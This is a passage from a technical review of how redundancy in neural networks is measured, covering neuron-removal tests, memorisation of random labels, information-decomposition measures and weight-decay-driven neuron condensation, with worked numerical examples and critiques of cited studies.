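A layer can have a high gain even when most of its added neurons are not redundant. If a layer grows from 100 neurons to 200 and its redundant neurons increase from 10 to 30, the gain is 3, but only 20 of the 100 added neurons are redundant. Casper and colleagues found that the number of neurons outside each category also grew with width, but more slowly.

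The counts of removable and redundant neurons in convolutional layers also use different units. The redundancy count treats each map of outputs as one neuron, whereas the removal test treats every position in the map as a separate neuron. Deleting scattered positions leaves neighbours that often carry nearly the same information, so the removal test disrupts the layer less than deleting whole maps would.

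A gain above 2 is evidence of learning only if untrained networks have a gain of 2. Casper and colleagues' argument for this assumes uncorrelated activations, which we can't expect when a layer is much wider than its input. Their synthetic task with ten inputs uses layers of 32 to 512 neurons. If we ignore biases, 65 components are enough to explain 95 per cent of the variance of any number of ReLU neurons that receive ten independent, normally distributed inputs. The widest layer therefore has at least 447 redundant neurons before training, or 87 per cent of its width, a much larger share than a random layer of 32 neurons could have. The first layer of the AlexNets has a similar limit, since each kernel receives only 75 numbers (5 by 5 pixels in three colours). The untrained baseline should therefore include networks of every width.

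The size of the starting weights affected which property developed. As AlexNets with smaller starting weights widened, their correlations barely changed, but they gained much more tolerance of neuron removal than those with larger starting weights. Whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution hardly mattered. The pattern didn't hold on synthetic data with 10,000 inputs, where the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy.

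Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation, separately or together, had only modest effects on the trends in AlexNet. Learning rate, batch size and further training after convergence made no clear difference either. The weight decay result need not contradict Doimo and colleagues, whose clones disappeared without weight decay. Removing it changed whether the residuals in their networks were correlated, which a count of components that ignores 5 per cent of the variance can't detect. The gain also doesn't reflect some effects of regularisation. It wouldn't change, for example, if a regulariser doubled the number of redundant neurons at every width.

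A wide network also does not have to develop surplus neurons to compute a simple function. Casper and colleagues describe inputs of N + 1 bits, where the label equals the first bit and also indicates whether the number of ones among the other N bits is odd. One neuron can read the first bit, but a network could instead use 2ᴺ neurons, each detecting one pattern of the other N bits. With N = 3, there are eight such neurons, and each matters for an eighth of the inputs. Together they form a lookup table, which is also the simplest picture of how a network might memorise.

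### Networks fitted to random labels

If memorisation works like a lookup table, a network that memorises should have few redundant neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by shuffling some or all of the training labels. They used a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They deleted neurons, or whole feature maps in the convolutional networks, in ten random orders and measured accuracy on the training examples. All the networks began with almost perfect training accuracy, so the test shows how quickly each one loses that accuracy as neurons are deleted.

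Networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy sooner, although more corruption didn't always mean a faster decline. Adding random noise to all the neurons gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR10. This is a useful control, because noise disturbs combinations of neurons as well as individual ones.

Morcos and colleagues then trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the correct CIFAR10 labels, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images tolerated the removal of more neurons than the five that did worst. In another experiment, which trained two networks for each of 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Tolerance to removal therefore also predicts generalisation among networks trained on correct labels, but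 a setting such as the learning rate could affect both without one causing the other.

The choice of replacement value also matters. In their CIFAR10 networks, fixing a deleted neuron at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. This can happen when a neuron is usually inactive. If it outputs 10 for one input in ten and 0 otherwise, zero is correct for nine of the ten inputs, while the average of 1 is wrong for all of them. In the small networks of Mele and colleagues, by contrast, most of the damage from zeroing was a shift in the output that a corrected constant could repair. We should therefore run the test with both zero and the average.

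Dropout complicates the comparison, because copies of memorised information can protect it when neurons are removed. Morcos and colleagues reason that training with dropout encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. For example, if two neurons hold the same information, a dropout rate of 20 per cent silences both 4 per cent of the time, but deleting half the layer removes both 25 per cent of the time. Results on MNIST were consistent with this reasoning. Networks trained with dropout rates of 10 to 30 per cent lost little training accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the dropout rate, whatever labels they were trained on. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels declined much faster. A removal test on a network trained with dropout must therefore remove a much larger fraction of neurons than the dropout rate.

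Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations using their average and spread over a group of examples, also made networks more tolerant of deletion. If only one of two networks uses batch normalisation, a difference in their tolerance may be unrelated to memorisation.

Casper and colleagues also used random labels, but their result seems to be the opposite. In both AlexNet and ResNet56, the number of redundant neurons grew faster than the layer's width, even though random labels leave nothing general to learn. So, as they conclude, redundancy doesn't imply generalisation. All their networks of normal width or above fitted at least 99 per cent of the random labels. They don't report the same for the narrower networks, so part of the growth in redundancy might come from wider networks fitting labels that narrower ones couldn't.

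The studies agree better once we distinguish removable neurons from redundant ones. Morcos and colleagues measured how well networks tolerate the removal of neurons, but did not count linearly dependent neurons. Casper and colleagues found growing redundancy in ResNet56 on random labels, but the number of removable neurons did not grow faster than the layer. That is consistent with the idea that a memorising network needs its neurons. AlexNet fits this idea less well, since its number of removable neurons did grow faster than the layer on random labels.

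Morcos and colleagues compared networks at a fixed width, while Casper and colleagues measured growth across widths, so even these results don't directly conflict. A network with random labels could tolerate less deletion than one with correct labels at every width and still gain tolerance as it widens. The studies also used different examples. Casper and colleagues counted changed predictions on test images, where a network fitted to random labels has no right answer to preserve. Settling the matter would require deleting whole maps at several widths and counting changed predictions on the training images.

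A layer can be highly redundant by a component count and still depend on every neuron if it stores memorised labels in small differences between near-copies. Suppose that m is +1 or −1 according to a random label, and that earlier layers have learned to add a trace of it to a signal s with variance 1:

A = s + 0.1m
B = s − 0.1m

The correlation between A and B is 0.98, and one component explains 99 per cent of their variance, so the usual count treats one of them as redundant. But a readout with weights of 5 and −5 computes 5A − 5B = m and gets every training label right. Without B, the signal s no longer cancels and is much larger than the trace, so accuracy falls to 54 per cent if s follows a normal distribution. Retraining the readout would restore accuracy if A and B were exact copies with opposed weights, but it can't here because A alone contains very little information about the label.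 Neither study looked for this arrangement, but it shows why we should follow a low component count with a removal test and a retrained readout.

### Where memorised examples sit

Deleting neurons would separate redundancy from memorisation more cleanly if memorised examples were stored in their own neurons. According to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), researchers have not agreed on where these examples are stored, with some evidence pointing to the last layers and some to neurons scattered across the network.

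The best-known evidence for scattered neurons comes from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023). They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR10 with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled examples, they repeatedly deleted the feature map that mattered most to that example and least to the others, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 deletions for mislabelled examples and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The deleted maps came from many layers, which were much the same for both groups.

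This agrees with the faster decline that Morcos and colleagues found. But needing to delete only a few maps doesn't prove that those maps contain the memory. A mislabelled example may be close to a decision boundary, with its true label scoring a close second, so that any well-chosen disturbance switches the prediction back to the true label. This could happen even if the memory were spread over hundreds of neurons.

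Maini and colleagues also reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled examples, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network still gave mislabelled examples their wrong labels, and in many cases it did so for almost all of them. The layer was retrained without those labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. Memorised information can therefore be available from more than one place in the network, which is another reason not to treat redundancy as a sign of generalisation.

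More recent experiments suggest that networks often use the same neurons to generalise and to memorise. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of them with wrong sums. The networks first learned to add, giving correct sums even for the corrupted examples, and memorised the wrong sums only later. One neuron kept roughly the same pattern of activity throughout, but its activation for the corrupted example 3536 + 4028 = 6108 dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues replaced the activations in the higher layers with those from before memorisation, the network lost most of its memory of the wrong sums but still added correctly.

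Deleting that neuron would have removed part of the adding mechanism as well as the memory. Memorisation changes the neuron's activations on only a few of thousands of inputs, so the correlation between its activations before and after memorisation would hardly drop.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a similar mixture under much heavier noise. Their networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 neurons and learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Each neuron's weights over the 113 possible numbers form a wave that combines different frequencies. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron gave almost perfect test accuracy, even when 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong. The remaining frequencies held most of the memorised noise. Dividing the network by neuron rather than by frequency improved generalisation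 much less, because the rule and the noise shared neurons.

Attempts to force memorisation into chosen neurons have had mixed success. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for particular training examples and switched them off afterwards. Accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR10 examples fell from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent, while test accuracy rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training examples also fell, from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, and many of the examples the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) let repeated text update one set of a language model's neurons and all other text update another. As training went on, removing the neurons meant for memorisation increasingly harmed performance on new text. Both methods change training, so neither can show where an ordinary network stores memorised examples.

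Fragility is even weaker evidence that memorisation has specific components. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) infers this from its finding that noise disrupts language models' recall of memorised sequences even where later layers largely recover their normal activity. But reproducing an exact sequence may just require more precision than ordinary prediction, wherever the model stores it.

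### Removing neurons together

Deleting neurons one at a time can miss redundancy. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, the job fails only when both are deleted. Du and colleagues found a similar case in a transformer that answers questions about chains of relationships. Two of its attention heads, components that move information between words, both picked up the relationship that the network has to follow first ("mentor", in a question about the crush of Adam's mentor). Removing one head did not fully break the chain of reasoning, so the researchers removed both.

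To detect such backups, we compare the effect of joint removal with the sum of the single effects. The result depends on what the next neuron does with its inputs. Suppose A and B are exact copies that both output 1:

| Next neuron computes | Output with A and B | Output with one | Output with neither | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
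| A + B, but never more than 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B − 1, but never less than 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A and B act as backups for each other only when the output has a ceiling. This is also the only case in which removing both has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. When the next neuron requires both inputs, removing either one already causes all the damage, so removing the other adds nothing. Yet A and B carry the same information in every row. Joint removal therefore measures how the network uses its neurons, and we still need their activations to find out whether they are copies.

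For the last hidden layer, the raw output always follows the first row, because the readout only adds up the neurons' contributions. We can detect backups there by counting changed predictions, since a prediction can stay the same while many small contributions are removed and then change when one more is.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied joint removal to Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The units were sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Kendiukhov removed features singly, in pairs and in triplets, and measured the effect on features in the last layer with the ratio

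R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where each d is an effect size, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The ratio was typically 0.74 for pairs. For seven triplets of features linked to the same biological process, it averaged 0.59. Joint effects were smaller than the sum in 94.1 per cent of the cases and larger in only 0.14 per cent. Kendiukhov calls the smaller joint effects redundancy. The rarity of larger ones, on this interpretation, shows that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once.

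This interpretation is backwards for removal. If a gate needs every input, removing the inputs together has a smaller effect than the sum of the individual effects, with a ratio of ½ for two features and ⅓ for three, as in the last row of the table. Backup copies would give ratios above 1, which Kendiukhov almost never found. The results are evidence against backups among these features, but they can't rule out gates.

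The ratios would also be low if the three features were successive steps in one computation. Each triplet contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. If the layer 0 feature acts on the last layer through the other two, removing any one of them breaks the same path, and removing all three does little more. The absolute values in the formula can also lower the ratio, because two changes in opposite directions cancel when they occur together, but their sizes are added in the denominator.

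The effect size may even create the pattern by itself. Suppose it divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across cells, and that removing each feature causes an average change of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the changes are independent and add up, removing two features gives an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The effect size is then 1.41, and the ratio is 1.41/2, or 0.71. For three features, the ratio is 0.58. These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the features in this example don't interact. The one triplet that mixed features from two biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, no higher than the others, which is hard to explain if low ratios reflect shared biological information.

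A better test for backups would choose neurons from a single layer, so that none can act through another. It would measure the raw, signed change in the network's output for each input, and compare suspected copies with randomly chosen pairs. Suppose that removing both suspected copies has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, that the random pairs show no such excess, and that the suspected copies' activations are highly correlated on held-out inputs. This would be good evidence that the network uses one as a backup for the other.

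## Measuring shared information directly

Two neurons can share information even when their activations are uncorrelated. Neurons u and v from the earlier example have a correlation of 0, although v is the square of u. Linear reconstruction also fails here, because the best linear prediction of v from u is v's average. Mutual information does detect the dependence because, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, it is zero only when two variables are independent.

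### Information about the label

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a label before we look at the network:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Here p(y) is the share of inputs with label y, and the unit is the bit. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and ten have 3.32. The mutual information between a neuron X and the label is the average reduction in this uncertainty when we see the neuron's activation:

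I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains. If a neuron always leaves us 90 per cent sure of one of two equally common labels, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the neuron provides 0.53 bits. In the earlier example, u and v each provide the full 1 bit about whether u is far from zero.

Two neurons that each provide 1 bit may provide the same bit or different ones. To find out, we also need their joint information, I(S₁,S₂;Y), which treats the pair of activations as a single observation. It has four parts. Redundancy (Red) is available from either neuron, unique information (Unq₁ or Unq₂) from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) only from both together. Therefore:

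I(S₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁
I(S₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂
I(S₁,S₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

If we subtract the first two lines from the third, the unique parts cancel. The two single terms count the redundancy twice and the joint term counts it once, so

I(S₁,S₂;Y) − I(S₁;Y) − I(S₂;Y) = Syn − Red

Three cases show what this difference can reveal. All the bits in them are independent coin tosses.

- **Two copies.** Both neurons output the label, a single bit. The difference is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.
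- **Exclusive-or.** The neurons output separate bits, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither neuron alone helps us guess the label, but together they determine it. The difference is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.
- **A mixture.** S₁ outputs the pair (a, b), S₂ outputs (a, b xor c), and the label is (a, c). A neuron with four activation levels can output such a pair. Each neuron provides a, but we need both to work out c. The difference is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, although there is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

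*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses an example equivalent to this mixture to warn that a difference of 0 does not mean redundancy and synergy are both absent. Two neurons with nothing in common can also give 0. If S₁ outputs a, S₂ outputs c and the label is (a, c), the difference is again 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

### Choosing a measure of redundancy

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition to separate the four parts. The three equations above can't determine four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition, and Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. For each possible label, they calculate how much information each neuron provides about that label, keep the smaller amount, and average the results over the labels. The other three parts follow by subtraction.

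This definition compares amounts of information without checking that the neurons provide the same information. Two independent neurons that output a and c each provide 1 bit about every label, so the definition assigns them 1 bit of redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) therefore argues that the definition doesn't fully capture redundancy, and Griffith and Koch call a similar result "palpably strange".

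Griffith and Koch start from synergy instead. They keep each neuron's relation to the label fixed, vary the relation between the neurons, and find the least information the pair could jointly carry about the label. Synergy is any information the real pair carries beyond this minimum.

A more recent measure, shared exclusions, asks what we would learn if we knew only that at least one of the two observed activations was correct. It defines redundancy as the average of

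log₂ [ P(y | S₁ = s₁ or S₂ = s₂) / P(y) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the observed activations and y is the true label. The table applies all three measures to the same cases. Each cell gives redundancy first and synergy second, in bits.

| Case | Syn − Red | Williams and Beer | Griffith and Koch | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Exclusive-or | +1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.58, 0.42 |
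| Mixture | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Two independent neurons | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.42, 0.42 |

Only Griffith and Koch's measure distinguishes the last two rows. But independent neurons arguably have some redundancy. If the true label is (0, 0), the first neuron rules out (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second rules out (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both rule out (1, 1), and reducing four labels to three provides log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, of information. The value for exclusive-or is negative because knowing that at least one activation is correct lowers the probability of the true label from ½ to ⅓.

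Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best. No measure can have every property that seems reasonable, because several are incompatible. The problem is worse for larger groups of neurons. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved that a two-neuron decomposition closely related to Griffith and Koch's can't be extended to more neurons within Williams and Beer's scheme without making some parts negative. Anyone who reports a redundancy in bits should therefore name the measure and, ideally, repeat the calculation with another.

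Neurons that copy the same signal can also show synergy. In the toy layer, suppose the target is s itself and everything follows a normal distribution. One noisy copy of s provides 1.73 bits about it, and two copies provide 2.20. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a common measure of redundancy, which takes the smaller of the amounts that the two neurons provide individually. That gives 1.73 bits of redundancy and 0.47 bits of synergy. According to Liardi and colleagues, several other measures agree with this one when there are two neurons and one target, all normally distributed. The synergy arises because averaging two noisy copies locates s more precisely than using one.

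### Networks with a few activation levels

Mutual information is of almost no use in an ordinary deterministic network with continuous activations. Two different images almost never produce the same activations, so the exact values identify the image and therefore its label. Every layer's mutual information with the label then equals the label's full entropy, even before training. The same is true of any single neuron whose activation differs even slightly for every image, so all such neurons look perfectly redundant. If the inputs are continuous, the information about the input is infinite. Rounding the recorded activations gives smaller values, but these measure how the activations cluster rather than the network's actual mutual information.

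Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, avoided the problem by limiting the neurons they analysed to eight or four activation levels during both training and use. They trained 20 fully connected networks on MNIST digits, each with three successive layers of five neurons. These networks classified 99.9 per cent of the training digits and 95.1 per cent of the test digits correctly. The researchers also trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR10. These classified 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 68.9 per cent of the test images.

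They used shared exclusions to divide each small layer's information about the label into parts. For each part α, let m(α) be the smallest number of neurons from which we can obtain it, and Π(α) the amount of information it contains. The representational complexity is the weighted average

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(S₁, …, S_W; Y)

For two neurons, the complexity equals 1 plus the synergy's share of the joint information. A value of 1 means that, on average, single neurons are enough. A value equal to the layer's width means we must observe every neuron to get any of the information. When Ehrlich and colleagues built an exclusive-or from two neurons with eight levels each, the complexity was about 1.9.

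In the MNIST networks, complexity fell over training and was lower in later layers. The CIFAR10 networks followed the same pattern after an early plateau, and their complexity ended close to 1. With a binary output code instead of one neuron per digit, the hidden layers' complexity rose briefly and then fell below the code's own complexity of 1.46, so the fall wasn't just a copy of the output format. Ehrlich and colleagues also estimated the layers' intrinsic dimension, which fell during training but showed no consistent order across layers.

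### Does low complexity mean redundancy?

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and one outputs the label while the other four never change. Complexity is 1, because we can read everything about the label from a single neuron. If all five neurons output the label, complexity is also 1. Deleting the informative neuron from the first layer destroys all the information, but we could delete any four neurons from the second without losing any. A fall in complexity towards 1 therefore shows that the label has become easier to read from single neurons, but not how many neurons carry it.

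Complexity can also be high when one neuron is enough to determine the label. Suppose one neuron outputs a binary label and a second outputs one of eight levels at random. The shared-exclusions measure gives a redundancy of log₂(16/9), or 0.83 bits, even though the second neuron carries no information about the label. The synergy is also 0.83 bits, so the complexity is 1.83. Part of the fall in complexity during training could therefore reflect neurons losing irrelevant variation, even if we still need to read the same number of them.

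The difference between training and test data is also hard to interpret. Late in training, complexity was consistently higher on test digits than on training digits. The gap was especially wide when Ehrlich and colleagues assigned the labels at random. In that experiment, complexity peaked around epoch 200, as training accuracy rose, then fell on the training digits but stayed much higher on the test digits. So a network can have low complexity on the training set even when it has memorised that set.

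When the labels are random, the gap may be largely a sampling effect. Nothing in the network can predict random labels on new images, so the true information is zero. A finite sample still produces a little apparent information, about 0.0008 bits for one neuron with eight levels, ten labels and 60,000 images. If the five neurons jointly produce 1,000 different patterns, the apparent joint information is about 0.11 bits. Nearly all of this joint information seems to require several neurons, which raises the complexity. The sampling effect doesn't explain the gap for networks trained on correct labels, and Ehrlich and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about overfitting from either result.

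### Wider layers

The full decomposition of five neurons has 7,579 parts, and that of six has more than 7.8 million. For five neurons we can calculate only 31 mutual information values with the label, one for each group of neurons, so almost everything else in the decomposition depends on the chosen measure of redundancy. Ehrlich and colleagues considered two ways of handling wider layers.

They could draw five neurons at random, as they did from a ten-neuron layer, but the error can then go in either direction. A sample of five misses information that requires six neurons, which makes complexity look too low. Sampling can also make complexity look too high, because information that seems to require two of the drawn neurons may be available from a single neuron outside the sample.

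Researchers could also merge neurons into groups and treat each group as one unit. If each group contains d neurons, the true complexity lies between the value measured for the groups and d times that value. Merging ten neurons into five pairs therefore leaves a useful range, since the true complexity is at most twice the measured value. But if we merged 500 neurons into five groups of 100 and measured 1.1, the true complexity could be anywhere from 1.1 to 110.

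Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues avoid the full decomposition in *Shannon observables* (2025) by calculating only averages that don't depend on the choice of redundancy measure. The average degree of redundancy is

r̄ = [I(S₁;Y) + … + I(S_W;Y)] / I(S₁, …, S_W; Y)

The average degree of redundancy, r̄, measures how many neurons can each provide a typical piece of information on their own. The average degree of vulnerability, v̄, has the same denominator, but its numerator adds up the information we would lose by removing each neuron in turn. Five copies of an informative neuron give r̄ = 5 and v̄ = 0, while one informative neuron and four constant ones give 1 for both. The number of quantities to calculate grows only in proportion to the width.

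They applied these averages to MNIST networks much like those of Ehrlich and colleagues. In all ten runs, the two deeper five-neuron layers ended with a higher degree of redundancy than the first, and vulnerability fell over training in every layer. In these networks, at least, the label became readable from more neurons, not just one specialised neuron.

Vulnerability also predicted the damage from removing a neuron. Across the three layers, a neuron's contribution to v̄ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the test accuracy lost when its activation was set to zero. In further networks, trained with one random neuron of a chosen layer silenced at each step, vulnerability in that layer fell by roughly a factor of 100. The average loss from removing a neuron fell from between 2.8 and 16.9 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent, but the degree of redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the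 first of the three layers. A layer can therefore withstand the loss of any one neuron without containing many copies, for example if any two of three neurons determine the label but none does so alone.

These averages can still hide redundancy. In the mixture of copied and exclusive-or bits, r̄ and v̄ are both 1, the same as for two independent neurons. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest also calculating them for selected groups of neurons, which helps if we already suspect which neurons belong together. The O-information, another summary for large groups, also gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy.

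In very wide layers, unrelated neurons can score as highly redundant simply because there are so many of them. Gutknecht and colleagues analysed up to 2,048 activations in a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces, with the photograph itself as the target. Vulnerability was approximately zero in all layers of the main network. But suppose 2,048 unrelated neurons each output a random 0 or 1 for each of 10,000 photographs. Each neuron provides 1 bit and identifying a photograph takes 13.3, so r̄ is about 2,048 / 13.3 = 154. Vulnerability is zero, because any 2,047 of the neurons already identify every photograph. Shuffling each neuron's outputs across the photographs separately would reveal the problem, because this destroys any relation between the neurons and yet the scores would stay the same.

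### Redundancy without a label

In October 2025, Bi, Zhu and Calhoun proposed a more general approach in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*. They define redundancy as the distance between the neurons' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. One version of this distance is the total correlation:

H(S₁) + … + H(S_W) − H(S₁, …, S_W)

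This gives 1 bit for the two copies, 1 bit for the mixture and 0 for the independent neurons, so it detects the shared bit that the difference misses. But it doesn't involve the label, so two neurons that copy an image's brightness score as highly as two that copy its category.

The proposal's main claim is that systems learning from finite, noisy data typically do best with an intermediate amount of redundancy. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun don't expect this to hold for every system, and they allow that networks trained to separate examples may still benefit from minimising redundancy. The mathematics doesn't establish the main claim. The first theorem assumes that the lowest achievable reconstruction error falls and then rises as redundancy increases, which already implies an intermediate optimum. The second relies on an upper and a lower limit on the error, but uses each in place of the other. Even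 used correctly, these limits wouldn't be enough, because an upper limit that falls as redundancy grows doesn't prevent the error from being smallest at zero redundancy.

The experiment uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in the hidden parts of images. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun trained four versions, each with a different strength of redundancy penalty, and then trained a linear probe for CIFAR-100 on each version.

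| Penalty | Spectral redundancy | Validation loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 35.6% |
| Weak | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 36.3% |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.0297 | 41.4% |
| Strong | 0.19 | 0.0315 | 39.6% |

Spectral redundancy is 1 − r/W, where r is an effective number of independent directions, similar to the participation ratio. It is high when a few directions hold most of the variance, so even independent neurons can score above zero. For example, two independent neurons with variances of 9 and 1 score 0.31. The evidence that too little redundancy is harmful is one 1.8-point drop on one task. The strong penalty also raised the validation loss, so it may have harmed the network in some other way. Repeated runs at more penalty strengths would show whether the peak is real, but we would still need a measure that involves the label to know whether the redundancy was relevant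 to the task.

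## Checking whether training could have produced redundancy

A positive result on any of these tests is easier to believe if we know how training could have produced the redundancy. The neurons of a wide layer start with random weights that point in different directions, so something during training has to align them. Researchers have worked out how this happens in small networks, but their experiments seem to give conflicting results about which training settings matter, particularly weight decay.

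### How neurons come to share a direction

During training, many neurons' input weights can align along a few shared directions, which is called condensation. The simplest case is a network with one number x as its input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes ReLU(wx + b), and the network multiplies each result by that neuron's output weight a and sums the products. We can draw (w, b) as an arrow with length r and angle θ. Two neurons with the same angle have proportional activations, so we can merge them into one.

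At any moment in training, the network has an error eᵢ on each of its n training examples, equal to the prediction minus the label. For every possible angle, we can calculate

q(θ) = (1/n) Σ eᵢ ReLU(xᵢ cos θ + sin θ)

q is the average product of the error and the output of a neuron with that angle and length 1. If q is negative, the predictions tend to be too low where such a neuron is active, so giving it a larger positive output weight would reduce the loss.

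Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive how fast each neuron turns:

dθ/dt = −2 (a/r) q′(θ)

where q′ is the slope of q. A neuron with a positive output weight moves downhill on the curve towards a minimum of q, and one with a negative output weight moves uphill towards a maximum. All the neurons move on the same curve because they share the same errors. Neurons that start at different angles can therefore end up at the same one.

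Under mild conditions, the curve has at most 4n minima and maxima, where n is the number of training examples. With four examples there are at most 16, so 200 neurons would have to share them. The limit is much less informative for large datasets, since 50,000 examples would allow 200,000 minima and maxima even if the network took only one number as input.

### Small starting weights and the lazy regime

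How far the neurons turn depends on how long the errors last. If the starting weights are very small, the network's output stays close to zero at first, so the errors hardly change. The neurons can then align before the network has fitted much of the data.

Xu and colleagues show this in their overview of condensation, using a network of 100 ReLU neurons whose starting weights have a typical size of 0.0001. The network learned a curve built from four ReLU functions. Its neurons first gathered along a few directions, and the number of directions grew as the fit improved. A network like this can look more redundant early in training than at the end, whereas Doimo and colleagues saw the reverse in their image classifiers.

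With large starting weights, a wide network can remove its errors through tiny changes to many neurons, before any neuron's weight vector has changed direction much. This is called lazy training, or the lazy regime, and no condensation occurs in it.

The boundary between the regimes depends on how the starting weights scale with the width m. If the input and output weights both typically start at a size of m^(−γ), the boundary is at γ = 1/2 for infinitely wide networks, according to the theorems in the overview. Common software defaults also use an exponent of 1/2, but they base the size on a layer's number of inputs, or on the average of its inputs and outputs, so we can't tell which regime a network is in from the name of its default. The boundary is also not sharp at ordinary widths. With 200 neurons, an exponent of 0.4 gives weights of about 0.12, and an exponent of 0.5 gives 0.07.

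The overview measures movement as the size of the change in the input weights divided by their starting size. This works without weight decay, but decay can make the measure large without changing the direction of any neuron's input weights. If decay halves every weight, for example, the measure is 0.5. The cosine similarity between each neuron's starting and final input weights avoids this problem because it depends only on direction.

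The AlexNet experiments of Casper and colleagues don't test one regime against the other, even though their results seem to contradict the theory. Correlations grew more with width when the starting weights were larger, but the two initialisation methods they compared, Glorot and He, scale weights with width by the same exponent. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the two methods' weights differ in size only by a factor of about 1.4.

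### What weight decay does after fitting

Xu and colleagues studied whether weight decay could cause condensation in a network that would otherwise stay in the lazy regime. Their main experiment used 200 ReLU neurons, a starting exponent of 0.4 and only four training points:

| Input x | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label y | 2/15 | 0 | 0 | 2/15 |

The target function is flat in the middle and rises on both sides, with bends at −1/3 and 1/3. Two ReLU neurons can represent it. Training ran for 80,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.001. Each epoch was a single update on all four points.

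The angular equation contains no term for weight decay because decay shrinks w and b in the same proportion, which shortens the arrow without turning it. Decay affects the angle indirectly, by preventing the errors from reaching zero. If every error were zero, q would be zero at every angle and the neurons would stop turning.

After the initial fit, the errors settle close to

e = −λ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

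Here y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix, and K is the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly small weight changes affect the predictions. With a single training example, the formula becomes −λy/(K + λ). If K is 1 and λ is 0.001, the prediction is too low by about 0.1 per cent of the label. Halving all the weights would divide K by four and raise the error to about 0.4 per cent. As weight decay shrinks the weights, the remaining errors grow and turn the neurons more strongly.

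Xu and colleagues divide the run into three stages:

1. **Fitting.** The error on the training points reaches its minimum at epoch 447. The neurons still point in widely scattered directions.
2. **Compression.** The neurons' amplitudes (|a| × r) shrink and level off around epoch 16,000. The minima of q become much deeper, and the directions begin to narrow but remain dispersed.
3. **Condensation.** The amplitudes barely change, but the neurons draw together into tight groups, which are clearly visible at epoch 80,000. The network's output also moves closer to the target between the training points, so test error falls long after the initial fit.

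The amplitudes level off because fitting and decay come into balance. Decay makes |a| and r more nearly equal, and once they match, the amplitude A of a neuron with a positive output weight follows

dA/dt = −2A (λ + 2q(θ))

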